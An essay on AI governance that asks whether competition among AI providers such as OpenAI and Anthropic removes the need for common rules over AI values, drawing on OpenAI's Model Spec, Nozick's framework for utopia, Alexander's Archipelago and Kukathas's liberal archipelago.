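# Does a Market of Many AI Providers Still Need a Common Authority over Values?

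## What AI providers decide, and the claim that competition settles it

An AI provider is a company or group that offers an AI system and decides how it behaves by default. Most of these systems run on large language models, programs that learn to produce text from enormous collections of writing. OpenAI offers ChatGPT, Anthropic offers Claude, and Google, Meta, xAI and several Chinese firms have their own. People ask these systems about medicine, politics, religion, money and raising children, and on many of those subjects no answer satisfies everyone. The system still responds, and its response depends a good deal on choices its provider made earlier.

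Having many AI providers can seem to remove the need to settle whose values AI should hold, because a user who dislikes how one system behaves can switch to another. This idea resembles the philosopher Robert Nozick's proposal for a society of many communities, each living by its own values inside a shared framework. Judging this idea for AI requires knowing what a provider decides and what it leaves to others.

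### How values get into a system

A developer first trains a language model to predict the next piece of text, until it can continue almost any passage in almost any voice, a bigot's as readily as a doctor's. The developer then turns the model into an assistant by training it on sample conversations and using reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model produces many answers, a person or another program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Much of what people call a system's values enters at this stage, because whoever does the scoring needs a standard.

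OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives the example of a user who wants help with a business plan for a tobacco company. It marks an answer that helps with the plan as correct, and one that starts by raising ethical questions about the venture as a violation. A public-health doctor might well prefer the second answer. Neither is wrong in the way that a sum can be wrong, and OpenAI itself calls decisions about what is "helpful and safe" inherently value-laden.

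The tobacco case comes from the Model Spec, the public document in which OpenAI describes how it wants its models to behave. The first edition dates from 2024, and OpenAI announced the current one on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. This edition groups the guidance around five values, which CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* lists as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

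OpenAI trains its models to follow the Spec and tests them on scenarios that cover as many of its statements as possible, but the models still fall short. OpenAI concedes that training lags behind new versions, that it sometimes accidentally teaches the wrong behaviour, and that it can never cover every situation. A person who chose ChatGPT after reading the Spec would be relying on a description of what OpenAI wants, which is usually up to three months ahead of the product.

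Separately, providers set usage policies that tell customers what they may use the product for, and OpenAI adds monitoring and enforcement outside the model. A provider can therefore block a use by training the model to decline it, or by forbidding it and watching for breaches.

### What the provider leaves to customers and users

OpenAI leaves many choices to users and to developers, its term for other businesses that build products on its models. People use the models through those products or through ChatGPT. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) describes how OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the limits, developers direct their applications within those limits, and users steer within whatever room remains. The October 2025 edition of the Spec (OpenAI, 2025) gives every instruction one of five levels of authority. When two instructions conflict, the one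 with the higher level takes precedence.

| Level | Who can change or override it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Only OpenAI, by rewriting the Spec or its detailed policies | No help with weapons of mass destruction |
| System | Only OpenAI, which can vary it by product | Rules that depend on the user's age |
| Developer | The business that builds on the model | A shop limits its assistant to questions about its own goods |
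| User | Users or developers, by asking explicitly | Objectivity on contested subjects |
| Guideline | Users or developers, even by implication | No swearing, unless the user wants a realistic pirate |

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the newsletter writer Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new edition with the old and found that the red lines had not changed and the hierarchy had changed little.

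A default is a decision about values, even when users can switch it off. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, a French report on the new edition, describes a user who has told ChatGPT that he is a convinced Democrat and then asks about a US Supreme Court ruling. ChatGPT should give him the arguments of both camps unless he explicitly asks for a partisan reading. But someone who thinks one camp is defending an injustice will not regard a balanced presentation as neutral, and people who never change the defaults get OpenAI's view of what fairness requires.

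Nobody outside OpenAI can switch off its root-level rules, most of which concern catastrophe, physical harm and crime. But according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company added a root-level section on real-world ties in October 2025. It discourages language that could contribute to a user's isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant, even where the user sees the assistant as a kind of companion. Some adults want that kind of attachment and would say that the choice is theirs, but they cannot have it from ChatGPT and would have to look for another provider.

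OpenAI also decides which level a rule belongs to. One principle says that a model should limit and report the side effects of its actions. In the new edition, OpenAI moved this principle from the root level, where it bound everyone, to the user level, where an explicit instruction can override it. Mowshowitz regrets the move, though he reports that it makes no practical difference according to the AI model he consulted.

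### Where two providers differ and where they agree

Anthropic has a similar document, which it calls a constitution. The two companies differ on whether a model should follow rules from the people in charge of it or act on its own good character. OpenAI chose rules. It explains that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one it wants its models to pursue by themselves, and that a model should follow the chain of command even when some people would disagree with the result. Mowshowitz observes that Anthropic emphasizes character and virtue, and he thinks the new Spec has, if anything, widened the contrast. He points out that OpenAI dropped a section on loving humanity and counted this as removing style guidance, though he doesn't consider loving humanity a matter of style. The constitution Anthropic published in January 2026 tells Claude to refuse even Anthropic if the company asks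 for something seriously unethical.

The differences between providers are easy to overstate. Anthropic, like OpenAI, ranks itself, its business customers and its users in an order of trust. OpenAI now wants GPT to consider what a user might think on reflection, raise the point, and then let the user decide. Someone who wants help with a spreadsheet would probably not notice the differences.

OpenAI and Anthropic both prohibit helping anyone build weapons capable of mass killing, and neither lets customers lift the ban. OpenAI lists biological and nuclear weapons among its red lines. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution includes a matching ban among its "hard constraints," a short list that no instruction can override. But each company adopted the ban for itself and could in principle drop it, so they are not yet bound by a common rule.

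### Authority, legitimacy and common rules

A *common rule* is one that binds every provider in a market, whatever values the provider holds. A statute forbidding AI systems to help with such weapons would be a common rule, and even a provider who saw nothing wrong with helping would have to comply. Whoever sets a common rule is a rule-maker. Legislatures and courts are the obvious candidates, but a private body with enough leverage over every provider, such as a very large buyer, could be one too.

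*Authority* here means being able to make decisions that hold for other people whether or not they agree. *Legitimacy* is the right to make rules for others, as distinct from the power to do so. A landlord who changes the locks decides who gets into the flat, whether or not he has the right to.

A small magazine with strong opinions hardly raises a question of legitimacy, since its readers came for the opinions and can stop reading. OpenAI's position is different. In the 2025 Spec, OpenAI refers to systems that interact with hundreds of millions of users, and compares AI to basic internet infrastructure. It concludes from this comparison that it should impose few unbreakable rules, which is reasonable. Yet people do not choose their infrastructure the way they choose a magazine, and whoever runs it makes decisions that look rather like public ones. A default on how to discuss a court ruling,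 repeated across that many users, could affect a country's public debate.

Any OpenAI employee can comment on the Model Spec or propose changes. OpenAI reports that dozens of people have contributed text and that a broad group from different departments approves the final version. It also collects comments from the public. In February 2025 it described pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules, and acknowledged that the studies did not yet reflect broad perspectives. These steps make the rules easier to inspect and criticise, but the staff of one firm still make the final decisions, which leaves open what entitles them to do so.

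OpenAI argues that if it trained models to decide which instructions to obey according to its own view of the social good, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". The chain of command is meant to avoid that by leaving most choices to developers and users. It does leave them many choices, but OpenAI still decides which rules nobody may override and what happens when a user has expressed no preference.

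Wang (2026), in *Final Authority in AI Governance*, accepts strong provider control over the most dangerous capabilities, but argues that a business that deploys an AI agent should have the final say over what the agent does within the business, because the business will answer for it. Wang works at a company and is promoting his own framework, and he focuses on actions inside firms, so his argument doesn't cover most of what chatbots tell the public. Still, answering for the consequences is one plausible basis for legitimacy. The argument from competition relies on another, consent.

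### The dissolution claim and the relocation claim

OpenAI used that argument on a small scale in its October 2025 Spec. It explained that it gave developers broad latitude in the belief that those who restrict their users too much will be "less competitive in an open market". The same reasoning, applied to the providers themselves, leads to the *dissolution claim* that competition among them removes the need for anyone to have authority over AI values.

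1. People disagree about the values on which AI systems should act.
2. Providers build different values into their systems. *(Needs testing.)*
3. Each user can choose a provider whose values he or she accepts, and can leave it for another. *(Needs testing.)*
4. So users live with values that they have chosen, and nobody imposes values on anybody.
5. So nobody needs authority over AI values.

People clearly disagree, but for competition to settle their disagreements, providers have to differ on the questions that divide their users. OpenAI and Anthropic differ over rules and character, yet both set a default of even-handedness on contested politics, so a user who wants an assistant that takes his side unprompted gains little by switching. Users' ability to choose also depends on *exit*, the real ability to leave one provider for another. An employee whose firm has bought a single assistant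 for everybody has little of it.

The argument also relies on two premises that are not in the list and need testing too. The first is that a provider's values affect only the people who chose that provider. But a job applicant whose CV an employer runs through Claude is an *outsider*, someone affected by a provider's system who never chose the provider. The second is that no common rule has already settled the questions on which providers would otherwise differ.

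Defenders of the *relocation claim* deny that last assumption, arguing that competition only moves authority over AI values to whoever sets the common rules. For example, people disagree about whether AI systems should discuss assisted dying with terminally ill adults. Suppose that a legislature forbade all of them to do so. Before the law, one provider might have allowed the conversation and another refused it, and a patient could have chosen between them. Afterwards, she could still switch providers, but each would refuse. Providers would still compete over everything else, but the legislature would have decided this question for everyone.

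The two claims need very different amounts of evidence. The dissolution claim holds only if there are no common rules, or if the existing ones have no *value content*. A common rule has value content to the extent that it settles a question on which providers or users disagree. A ban on supplying nerve gas recipes has almost none in practice, because no serious provider wants to supply them, though it may have some at the edges, where people can disagree about how much chemistry a student should get. The relocation claim needs only one common rule that settles a current disagreement. One can test whether a rule does this by asking whether some provider would behave differently without it, and whether some users would want that provider to.

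In the 2025 Spec, OpenAI listed keeping its "license to operate" among its goals, and breaking the law among the things that root-level rules exist to prevent. Mowshowitz notes that the new edition puts more emphasis on applicable laws at that level. OpenAI has therefore already committed itself to changing the model when a legislature changes the law. An outside rule-maker could reach every ChatGPT user this way, though whether that would affect anything contested depends on the laws themselves.

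A single narrow common rule would make the relocation claim true but not very interesting, so it also matters how many questions common rules settle and how important those questions are. Neither claim would fit if users had little real ability to leave a provider and common rules settled little. Authority over AI values would then have stayed with the providers.

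## The standard to judge by: Nozick's framework for many communities

The dissolution claim owes much of its appeal to an idea in Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), where he defends the minimal state. Such a state protects the rights of life, liberty, property and contract, but does not redistribute income, make people moral or protect them from themselves (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*). Nozick argues for it from individual rights in the first two parts of the book. In the third part, a single chapter of under forty pages, he sets the moral arguments for liberty aside, asks what the best possible society would be like, and arrives at the minimal state again, so readers who reject his theory of rights still have to answer this chapter. It is also the part that transfers most easily to AI, since the customers of an AI company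 need not share any theory of rights.

To see what the model demands, suppose three companies offer AI assistants and disagree about assisted dying. Alder's assistant discusses it frankly with any adult who asks. Birch, which is owned by a religious group, has an assistant that declines and suggests talking to a chaplain. Cedar's assistant also declines, but Cedar thinks no AI system should discuss assisted dying and wants its rivals forced to decline too.

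### A world that nobody wants to leave

Nozick begins with a thought experiment in which a person imagines a world to live in and chooses its inhabitants. Every rational inhabitant has the same power, and may either stay or leave for a world he imagines himself, whose rational inhabitants may do the same. Nozick calls a world an *association* if all its rational inhabitants may leave for any other such world they can imagine. If some may not, he calls it an "east-berlin", after the city that had a wall to keep its people in. An association is *stable* when no member can imagine another association that he would rather belong to and that he believes would last.

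The requirement that a world last rules out fantasies. A man might prefer a world in which everyone waits on him, but he knows the others would leave, so his preference does not count against the world he is in. For the same reason, nobody can be the absolute monarch of a stable world. His subjects would be better off in a copy of it without him, and they would go there. Nozick's general condition is that a stable association contains no smaller group whose members would each be better off in an association of their own, since that group would secede. Game theorists study a closely related idea, the core, which is the set of outcomes that no coalition could improve on for all its members by acting alone.

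Competition comes in when a newcomer asks to join. An association will admit him only if

U(admitting him) ≥ U(excluding him),

where U measures how well off the association is. In other words, its members must gain at least as much from his presence as they give up to him. If it offers him much less than it stands to gain, a second association that values him equally can offer a little more, then a third can outbid the second. He can imagine any number of associations, so they cannot collude to keep the offer low, and in the end he receives his marginal contribution, which is what his presence adds. Nozick remarks that associations competing for a member have the same structure as firms competing for a worker. AI providers competing for a user are not far off. In a market like this Alder could not hold its users on poor terms, because a provider just like it with better terms would always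 be available.

Nozick calls the argument intuitive and offers no formal proof, and he admits that he has not guaranteed that any stable group exists. Suppose that a community's total benefit equals the square of its number of members. If its n members share equally, each gets n²/n, which is n, so everybody does better in a larger community and people keep leaving for bigger ones. An AI provider whose product improved with every new user would attract people in a similar way, and they might end up with the largest provider even if they preferred the values of another.

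Nozick also forbids the imaginer to describe people in such a way that, as far as he knows, they are bound to prefer his world to any other. Otherwise he could fill his world with slaves who want nothing more than to be his slaves, and none of them would ever leave. Real companies can shape their customers' tastes, and they are under no such restriction.

### Why there have to be many

A stable world is the best possible world only in the sense that each person living in it judges it best. Ralf Bader's *The framework for utopia*, a chapter in a Cambridge companion to Nozick's book, defines a world as utopian if and only if it is stable. Because people judge by different standards, they will have different utopias. Bader adds that diversity has no value in itself on this account, so if everyone wanted the same thing, a single community would be ideal. By the same reasoning, twenty AI assistants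 that differed only on matters nobody cared about would be no better than one.

Nozick finds it incredible that one society could be best for everyone. He lists several dozen people, including Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Buddha, Frank Sinatra and Emma Goldman, and asks whether one kind of life would suit them all. He also points out that a society cannot have every good thing at once, and that people will accept different trade-offs. He concludes that "utopia will consist of utopias".

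Nozick asks readers who still believe in one best society how anybody would find it. They could use a *design device*, which means working out the ideal and building it, or a *filter device*, which starts with many candidates and eliminates the bad ones. He prefers the filter because designers know too little about creatures as complicated as people. Under his filter, people try out communities and leave or modify those they dislike. Some communities fail and others spread, and anyone can revive a failed idea when conditions change.

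This seems to me the best argument for having many AI providers, because it works even for someone who is sure there is a correct way for an assistant to talk about assisted dying. They should still doubt that one company could get it right on the first attempt, and the experience of Alder's and Birch's users would be useful evidence about what the correct way is.

Nozick's filter eliminates only communities that their own members abandon. An employer may be happy with a system that rejects good applicants for bad reasons, and the applicants cannot abandon it because they never joined it.

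### From imagined worlds to a real country

The real-world counterpart of these imagined worlds is a wide range of communities that people can join, leave and reshape. Nozick calls this arrangement the *framework* and the society it makes possible a *meta-utopia*, where people are free to try out their own utopias but nobody may impose one on others.

On page 307 Nozick lists four ways reality falls short of the model, and each has a counterpart in the AI market. First, people cannot create the companions they would like, so a few thousand people who want an assistant with their own values may be too few to pay for one. Second, real communities interfere with one another, as Cedar would if it attacked Alder's computers. Third, finding out about other communities and moving to them takes time and money, and so does comparing assistants and switching. Finally, some communities will try to keep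 their members ignorant of the alternatives, as Cedar might if its assistant misled anyone who asked about Alder.

Nozick admits that these differences are formidable. He says that since nobody can meet all the model's conditions, it is not obvious that people should meet as many as they can, because coming close might be worse than doing something quite different. He argues, but does not claim to prove, that the framework is better than arrangements still further from the model. So adding competition to an AI market need not bring it closer to the ideal. A market with free switching and dishonest descriptions might serve people worse than one with fewer providers who described their products honestly.

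### What the central authority has to do

Because real communities come into conflict, Nozick needs a central authority to keep order among them. He gives it four jobs, though he says only that the last must happen "in some way".

| Task | Page in Nozick | Counterpart in the AI market |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent communities from invading others or seizing their people or assets | 329 | Stop Cedar from sabotaging Alder's service |
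| Settle conflicts between communities that they cannot resolve peacefully | 329–330 | Rule on Birch's complaint that Alder copied its model |
| Enforce each person's right to leave | 330 | Make Cedar release a customer who wants to go |
| Ensure that children know of the alternatives | 330 | Ensure that a child who has grown up with one assistant learns that others behave differently |

An authority that did these things would be making common rules, so people who want no common authority cannot appeal to Nozick. He says on page 330 that he does not expect politics to wither away, and he leaves open how people would choose the authority and keep it within its limits. Even with a shorter list of functions, there would still be a state. The libertarian blog post *Has Nozick Failed to Give Us Utopia?* (Natural Rights Libertarian) reduces the authority's functions to preventing aggression and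 protecting exit, and reports that the political theorist Chandran Kukathas denies that the framework is equivalent to a minimal state.

Enforcing the ban on invasion requires almost no decisions about values, since hardly any provider would openly defend sabotage. Enforcing the right to leave requires more, which is a problem for anyone who defends the dissolution claim by saying that such an authority decides nothing about values. Nozick asks what a person may take with him, and whether he may go if the community paid for his education on the understanding that he would work there. An AI user who leaves Alder may want his conversation history and whatever the assistant has recorded about his habits and tastes. Alder may reply that the record is its own work, and the authority then has to favour one of them.

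Children are the hardest case. Nozick observes that a community might not want its young to know that "one hundred miles away is a community of great sexual freedom". Parents who chose Birch might feel the same about Alder. If the authority tells their children about Alder, it overrides the parents, and if it does not, the children may never have a real choice. Natural Rights Libertarian's *Nozick's Utopia and the Problem of Children* adds that parents in an isolated community could neglect a child's education so badly that the child could not cope anywhere else, which would destroy the freedom the framework is meant to promote. Nozick does not solve the problem, and whatever the authority does about it, its rule will have value content.

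Outside these tasks communities may do almost anything, including much that a libertarian would not want a state to do. Nozick mentions limits on which books may circulate and on sexual behaviour. The Fraser Institute's *A Framework for Utopia* gives the example of the Amish, who may live without electricity as long as they hold nobody captive. So Birch may be as paternalistic as it likes with its own customers, and Cedar may lecture its customers on every subject.

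The authority may not be paternalistic towards adults. On page 324 Nozick rules out even compulsory information programmes and waiting periods if their purpose is to correct people's supposed mistakes in choosing a new community. That seems to count against a law requiring every AI provider to explain its values to new customers. But he also worries about communities that keep their members ignorant, and a disclosure law might be a good remedy for that. Whether the law belonged in his framework would depend on whether legislators passed it to keep people free to leave or to save them from choosing badly, and they might well intend both.

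Nozick also considers communities that change after people have joined. He concedes that "If you don't like it here, leave" has less force than "don't join", because a person who has spent years in a place has friends and roots there. He answers that people can protect themselves by contract, insisting on compensation if the community departs from an agreed structure. Alder's customers would need such a clause if an update made its assistant behave like Birch's. A large company might get one from an AI provider, but I doubt many private users could.

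### Three kinds of utopian

On pages 319 and 320, Nozick sorts people with a vision of the ideal community into three types, according to what they want for everyone else. An *existential* utopian (Bader writes "existentialist"), such as Alder, wants a certain kind of community to exist for those who like it. A *missionary* utopian, such as Birch, wants everyone to live in that kind of community but will use only persuasion. An *imperialistic* utopian, such as Cedar, is prepared to force everyone into it.

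Alder can support the framework wholeheartedly. Birch will support it too, because Birch wants willing converts, though it won't admire a system that lets Alder flourish. Cedar will oppose the framework as long as anyone disagrees with Cedar's views.

Readers of Nozick disagree about whether the framework has room for a community like Cedar. *What is Utopia?* (2016), a post on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, holds that a meta-utopia could not accommodate an imperialist community. Bader calls this a common misreading, which he also finds in the critic Mark Fowler. On Bader's account, the framework excludes imperialistic behaviour but leaves imperialists free to form a community and run it on their own principles. Cedar could keep its strict assistant, its customers and its opinion of Alder, but it could not silence Alder. I think Bader is right about the community, though Nozick says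 in a footnote that the framework is incompatible with "utopians" of force and dominance. Anyone who regards silencing Alder as part of Cedar's utopia will be right to conclude that the framework makes that utopia impossible.

Only Cedar's conduct needs restraining, because its plan requires overriding people who have already said no. Alder can get everything it wants without interfering with anyone who refuses its product. Birch can advertise, argue and offer free trials, but anyone it fails to persuade can stay where they are. Nothing in the model calls for suppressing Cedar's opinions, since they do not stop anyone from belonging to the community they prefer.

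Nozick was thinking of communities that invade their neighbours. An AI company with Cedar's ambitions could get its way much more easily by asking the legislature for a statute forbidding every assistant to discuss assisted dying. If the legislature agreed, the police and the courts would enforce it. Nozick's authority could not agree, because he gives it no power over such questions and says that the framework should be "fixed as voluntary". A real market is safe from Cedar only if something prevents its rule-makers from passing such a statute. Competition among providers cannot do that, since the providers do not decide what a legislature may regulate.

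### The minimal state as common ground

Nozick is not very explicit about how all this supports the minimal state, and Bader reconstructs three arguments. One is that the minimal state is inspiring, and another that it is the best means of bringing utopia about. Bader finds the remaining one more promising than the claim about inspiration. It treats the minimal state as common ground for people with every sort of ideal:

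1. An association is utopian if and only if none of its members would rather belong to another association that they consider stable.
2. A framework is a meta-utopia if and only if every association in it is utopian.
3. A state that does more than the minimal state restricts what associations can be like.
4. For any such restriction, some possible people would prefer an association without it. So the more extensive state can be a meta-utopia only by luck, when nobody happens to want what it forbids.
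5. The minimal state leaves room for every association, whatever people turn out to want.
6. So the minimal state is the most extensive state that is compatible in principle with everyone's utopia.

Bader draws a corollary: if a more extensive state were a meta-utopia, its extra rules would have no effect, because nobody would want to do what they forbade. The statute against discussing assisted dying would have no effect in a country where no one wanted to discuss it with an AI system. If even one patient and one provider are willing, the statute has value content and keeps that patient from the assistant she thinks best. If Bader's reconstruction is right, every common rule with value content, beyond those needed to prevent coercion, denies someone the community they would consider a utopia.

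Nozick infers that nobody should oppose the minimal state in principle. People can object that the world is not ready for it, or that others currently have the wrong preferences, but they should agree that it would be adequate once everyone lived in the right kind of community.

However, the common-ground argument covers only a person's preferences about the association she belongs to. Suppose a customer of Birch wants her own assistant to decline to discuss assisted dying, wants her brother's assistant to decline too, and wants to live under a state that ensures both do. The argument covers only her first wish. The second is about other people's associations and the third is about the framework, and both may go unmet for her whole life under the minimal state.

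So people may choose their association but not their framework. Fowler criticised Nozick for this. "In the eyes of the communities", he wrote, "the minimal state is forcing its ideals on them." Bader agrees, and adds that every framework, not only the minimal state, imposes its ideals on people who would have preferred a different one. Having no framework would avoid the imposition, but only anarchists would have the arrangement they wanted.

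The same limit applies to AI users. A person unhappy with Alder can move to Birch, but she cannot switch providers to get a market in which AI systems never discuss assisted dying. A user's choice of provider is not consent to the rules that bind all providers.

### What Nozick can say in reply

Bader defends Nozick against the charge that he arbitrarily ignores some preferences. Simon Hailwood and Eric Mack had objected that Nozick could deal with imperialists only by tacitly relying on moral considerations. Bader answers that excluding these preferences follows from the meaning of utopia. If utopia is the best world for each of its inhabitants, the preferences that define it must be ones everybody can satisfy at the same time, whatever they happen to want. Preferences about one's own association pass this test, because Alder's customers can have their assistant while Cedar's have theirs.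 Preferences about other people fail it, because if Cedar's customers want Alder's to go without, the two groups cannot both get their way. Bader calls preferences about one's own association the largest non-arbitrary set that can always be satisfied together.

This is a good answer to Hailwood and Mack, but it gives Cedar little reason to cooperate. Cedar can say that it wanted a world without harmful conversations, not the world that was best for each person by that person's own standards.

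The restriction also excludes wishes that are much more reasonable than Cedar's wish to control Alder. For example, a job applicant wants the employer's AI system to judge her fairly. Because her wish is about how other people's systems behave, it seems to fall outside the protected set too. Most people would want to treat the two wishes differently, but that requires an account of what people may do to one another, which the argument about utopia was supposed to do without.

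Nozick offers such an account elsewhere, which gives him another reply. On page 273 he tells critics who say the minimal state isn't neutral that they cannot avoid the question of whether its rules have an independent justification. If its prohibitions are justified, it is no objection that they suit some people better than others. Late in life he held that a society should coercively demand only what he called the ethics of respect, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as a set of negative rights. On that basis he could tell Cedar that Alder's customers have a right to be left alone, whatever Cedar thinks of it. I find this stronger than the reply from the meaning of utopia, but it makes the case for the framework depend on a theory of rights, so people who reject the theory no longer have a separate reason to accept the framework. An AI rule-maker who argued this way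 would have to defend the content of its rules, and could not just point to the number of providers.

Nozick can also say that the imposition is slight. He argues on page 331 that it occurs at a very general level and leaves room for a great variety of lives. People may even use their freedom to sign some of it away. Cedar's customers may choose strict terms that they cannot switch off, but they lose power over people who did not sign.

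Some critics reject the idea that utopia depends on what its members think of it. A doctor may believe that Alder's assistant is bad for patients however much they like it. Bader replies that an ideal society should at least be one its members can recognise as good. He adds that people who believe in an objectively best society can hardly be sure they know its details, so they too have reason to rely on experiment and the filter. The doctor could accept both points and still want to stop an experiment that was killing people.

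### How far the argument reaches

Even where it succeeds, the common-ground argument sets only an upper limit on the state. Bader points out that it gives no reason to have even a minimal state, so a weaker state, or none, remains possible. In the AI market, the argument can therefore count against the statute on assisted dying but cannot establish that there should be an authority to protect Alder from sabotage. That claim needs other support, such as the observation that people cannot choose freely under attack.

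The upper limit is less firm if the aim is only to get closer to utopia. Bader's third argument, that the minimal state is the best means, depends on facts that may vary from place to place. A more extensive state might do better, for example by making it easier to move between communities. A law requiring AI providers to let customers take their records with them might do this, though it would also rule out a provider whose customers wanted it to keep no exportable records. Nozick grants in a footnote that taxing people who refuse to experiment might produce more useful experimentation than leaving them free.

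The two halves of Nozick's book also conflict over contracts. Suppose a firm signs up to Alder for three years and regrets it after one. Nozick's theory of rights allows Alder to hold the firm to its promise. His argument about utopia, as Bader reads it, requires that customers be free to leave whenever they would rather be elsewhere, whatever they promised earlier. A rule-maker who wanted to protect exit would need to know which argument to follow. Bader concludes that the chapter on utopia is best read as extra support for the theory of rights, and that it does not establish the minimal state by itself.

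The most awkward gap for AI concerns property. The central authority is supposed to stop communities from seizing each other's assets, but according to Bader, the utopia argument gives no clear account of what anybody owns. Suppose Birch trains its new assistant on millions of answers collected from Alder's assistant. Alder calls this theft, and Birch says it only read what Alder had made available to anyone who asked. If the authority sides with Alder, small groups may find it harder to build an assistant with their own values. If it sides with Birch, Alder may have less reason to spend money on its next assistant. Even an authority that did nothing but prevent seizures would have to decide whether this was one.

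## How much central authority other versions keep

Nozick gave his central authority four tasks, and even the simplest required someone to make disputed decisions. Later writers have borrowed his picture of many communities side by side but given the centre much more or much less to do. Scott Alexander's version has an army, a compulsory school lesson and a tax system. Chandran Kukathas wants no final authority. Séb Krier, who wrote with AI in mind, leaves most disputes to bargaining between software agents. Max Ramsahoye, who also expects advanced AI, proposes something like a world federation. The duties each of them leaves at the centre matter for the dissolution claim, because whoever performs them decides something for everybody.

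### A small government with a long list of duties

Alexander set out his version in *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014), on his blog Slate Star Codex. He begins with the liberal principle that people may do as they like unless they harm others. If harm means only violence and theft, a society can do nothing about a tobacco billboard, which injures nobody directly but leaves more people with cancer. But if harm includes indirect damage to the social fabric, every faction can endlessly accuse its opponents of causing it.

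To escape the argument, Alexander imagines a wizard who reveals an unknown archipelago and gives a free ship to any group large enough to start a self-sustaining colony. Conservatives found communities that show only wholesome films. Others found communities where every film must have strong minority characters, and some people who want to lose weight found one where nobody may leave an open box of doughnuts in the doctors' lounge. The wizard then sets up a united government, UniGov, whose duties pile up over a few paragraphs:

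- It commands an army, paid for by all the communities, that stops any of them from invading another.
- It stops externalities, which are harms that spill over from one community to others. Alexander's example is carbon emissions, and UniGov may use the army against a community that refuses to cut them.
- It prevents "memetic contamination". Each community decides how much contact it wants with outside ideas, and nobody may broadcast films or import televisions into a community that has refused them.
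- It enforces freedom of movement. Anyone who wants to leave can walk into a UniGov embassy and get a free ticket out, and a community that tries to stop them can expect UniGov to burn its city.
- It makes strict laws on child-rearing.
- It sends a representative to teach every child a compulsory class on the other communities and how to leave for one of them.
- It runs a capital city as a neutral home for people who don't want to live anywhere in particular, and the capital admits everyone.
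- It provides ships to groups that want to found new communities.
- It taxes people who play communities off against each other, such as parents who move somewhere with excellent schools and leave before they have to pay for anybody else's children.

Later, in a passage on racial segregation, he adds redistribution from richer communities to poorer ones and "a strong central government".

Alexander nevertheless says that UniGov "does very very little" and calls it a perfect night-watchman state, leaving aside the parts about children and taxes. Those are large exceptions, because an AI regulator with the same powers would decide what Birch's youngest users must learn about Alder, and what a customer owes a provider after using up its cheap introductory offer. It would also have to settle what counts as an externality. Hardly anyone would object to stopping emissions that threaten to destroy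 another island, but Cedar could also claim that Alder's assistant does harm by making assisted dying seem normal even to people who never use it. UniGov would have to hear the kind of argument that Alexander's founders sailed away to escape.

In *Why I think Archipelago is the worst post on Slate Star Codex*, a critic on the forum LessWrong complains that the wizard brings in a government that solves every problem. The critic asks who would join and control the army, who would pick the teachers and write the curriculum, and why islanders would love paying taxes to a government in which they have no vote. The critic also doubts that the capital could be neutral, and thinks it would only be less extreme than the islands.

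Commenters answered that Alexander offered a model for judging whether a change moves society in a good direction, not a blueprint. That is a fair defence of the post, but it does less to support the claim that choice can replace authority, because the islands get along only if UniGov has already made many contested decisions and made them well.

Alexander has a different worry, that people might not use their right to leave. Americans can move to Canada without much trouble, or to another state with a car and a rented room, but few do so for political reasons. He thinks property, friends, family and jobs keep people where they are.

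He is more hopeful about life online. The moderators of the sites he uses, and his own block list, already affect what he sees more than American censorship law does, and he wonders when national governments will become mostly irrelevant beside the norms of groups that people join voluntarily. This comes close to the dissolution claim, and it is a better comparison for AI assistants than islands are, because people can try another assistant without moving. But moderators have this much influence partly because American law leaves so much for them to decide. The government would matter more to someone in a country with strict censorship.

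### Doing without a final judge

Alexander's government grows because he keeps finding things that the islands cannot be trusted to do. Kukathas, a political theorist, trusts government less than Alexander does. In *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003), he argues that the free society is an archipelago of competing and overlapping jurisdictions with no hierarchy of authority. Norton (2021), reviewing the book in *Illiberal groups in a liberal society*, explains that the liberal society is the sea and the associations are the islands. Members make and enforce their own island's rules, and anyone who won't comply leaves or faces exclusion. The society is liberal because people can form islands and move between them, even if life on a given island is strict. Norton adds that freedom of association is valuable even to people with no interest in freedom, because it lets them live by their consciences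 whether or not they chose their beliefs.

Kukathas (2001) explains why, unlike most liberals, he does not want even one standard of justice to apply in every community. He describes two imaginary societies that accept the same principle, that nobody may start using force against another person or that person's property. In the *Federation of Liberty*, the principle governs only dealings between communities. A community may abolish private property or silence its dissenters, and outsiders must leave it alone as long as it attacks none of them. In the *Union of Liberty*, the principle protects every individual inside every community, so people lack a liberty only if they have explicitly given it up.

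Most people would prefer the Union. Kukathas works out what they would be committing themselves to:

1. If every community must respect liberty, somebody has to say what liberty requires. People disagree about that, so one interpretation must prevail over the others.
2. Several authorities might reach several interpretations, so only one authority can set the standard.
3. Upholding the standard means intervening in communities that have attacked no outsider. The law therefore has to say what rules each community must have, as well as how communities must treat each other.
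4. Communities cannot judge their own compliance, or all of them would declare that they had passed. So there must be a central court with the final word.
5. The most powerful groups will try to capture that court, and will more than likely succeed.

The Union might then enforce one official idea of liberty on people who sincerely hold another. The same argument applies to AI with few changes. Suppose a legislature requires every assistant to treat its users fairly. Someone must define fairness, check Alder and Birch against the definition, and punish whichever fails. The largest provider will have the strongest reason to influence whoever does this, and will probably have the most lawyers. The argument is harder to dismiss than most complaints about regulation because it does not assume that regulators are foolish or corrupt at the start.

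Kukathas acknowledges that the Federation might contain no community that values liberty. Some people might inherit debts they could never pay off, others might grow up without hearing that they could live differently, and slavery might be lawful in places. Outsiders need not return anyone who escapes, and a captive can appoint an agent to free her by force, since that counts as self-defence. But a would-be rescuer may not break in to find out whether there are captives, and libertarians who broadcast news of people's rights cannot stop a community from jamming the signal.

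He calls the choice between the two societies invidious, denies that there is a third option, and prefers the Federation because nobody should hold power that cannot be appealed. He adds that a strong centre offers no guarantee. He says that the most libertarian constitution the world has known accepted slavery, and that the most notable defender of the American Union would have kept slavery to save the Union.

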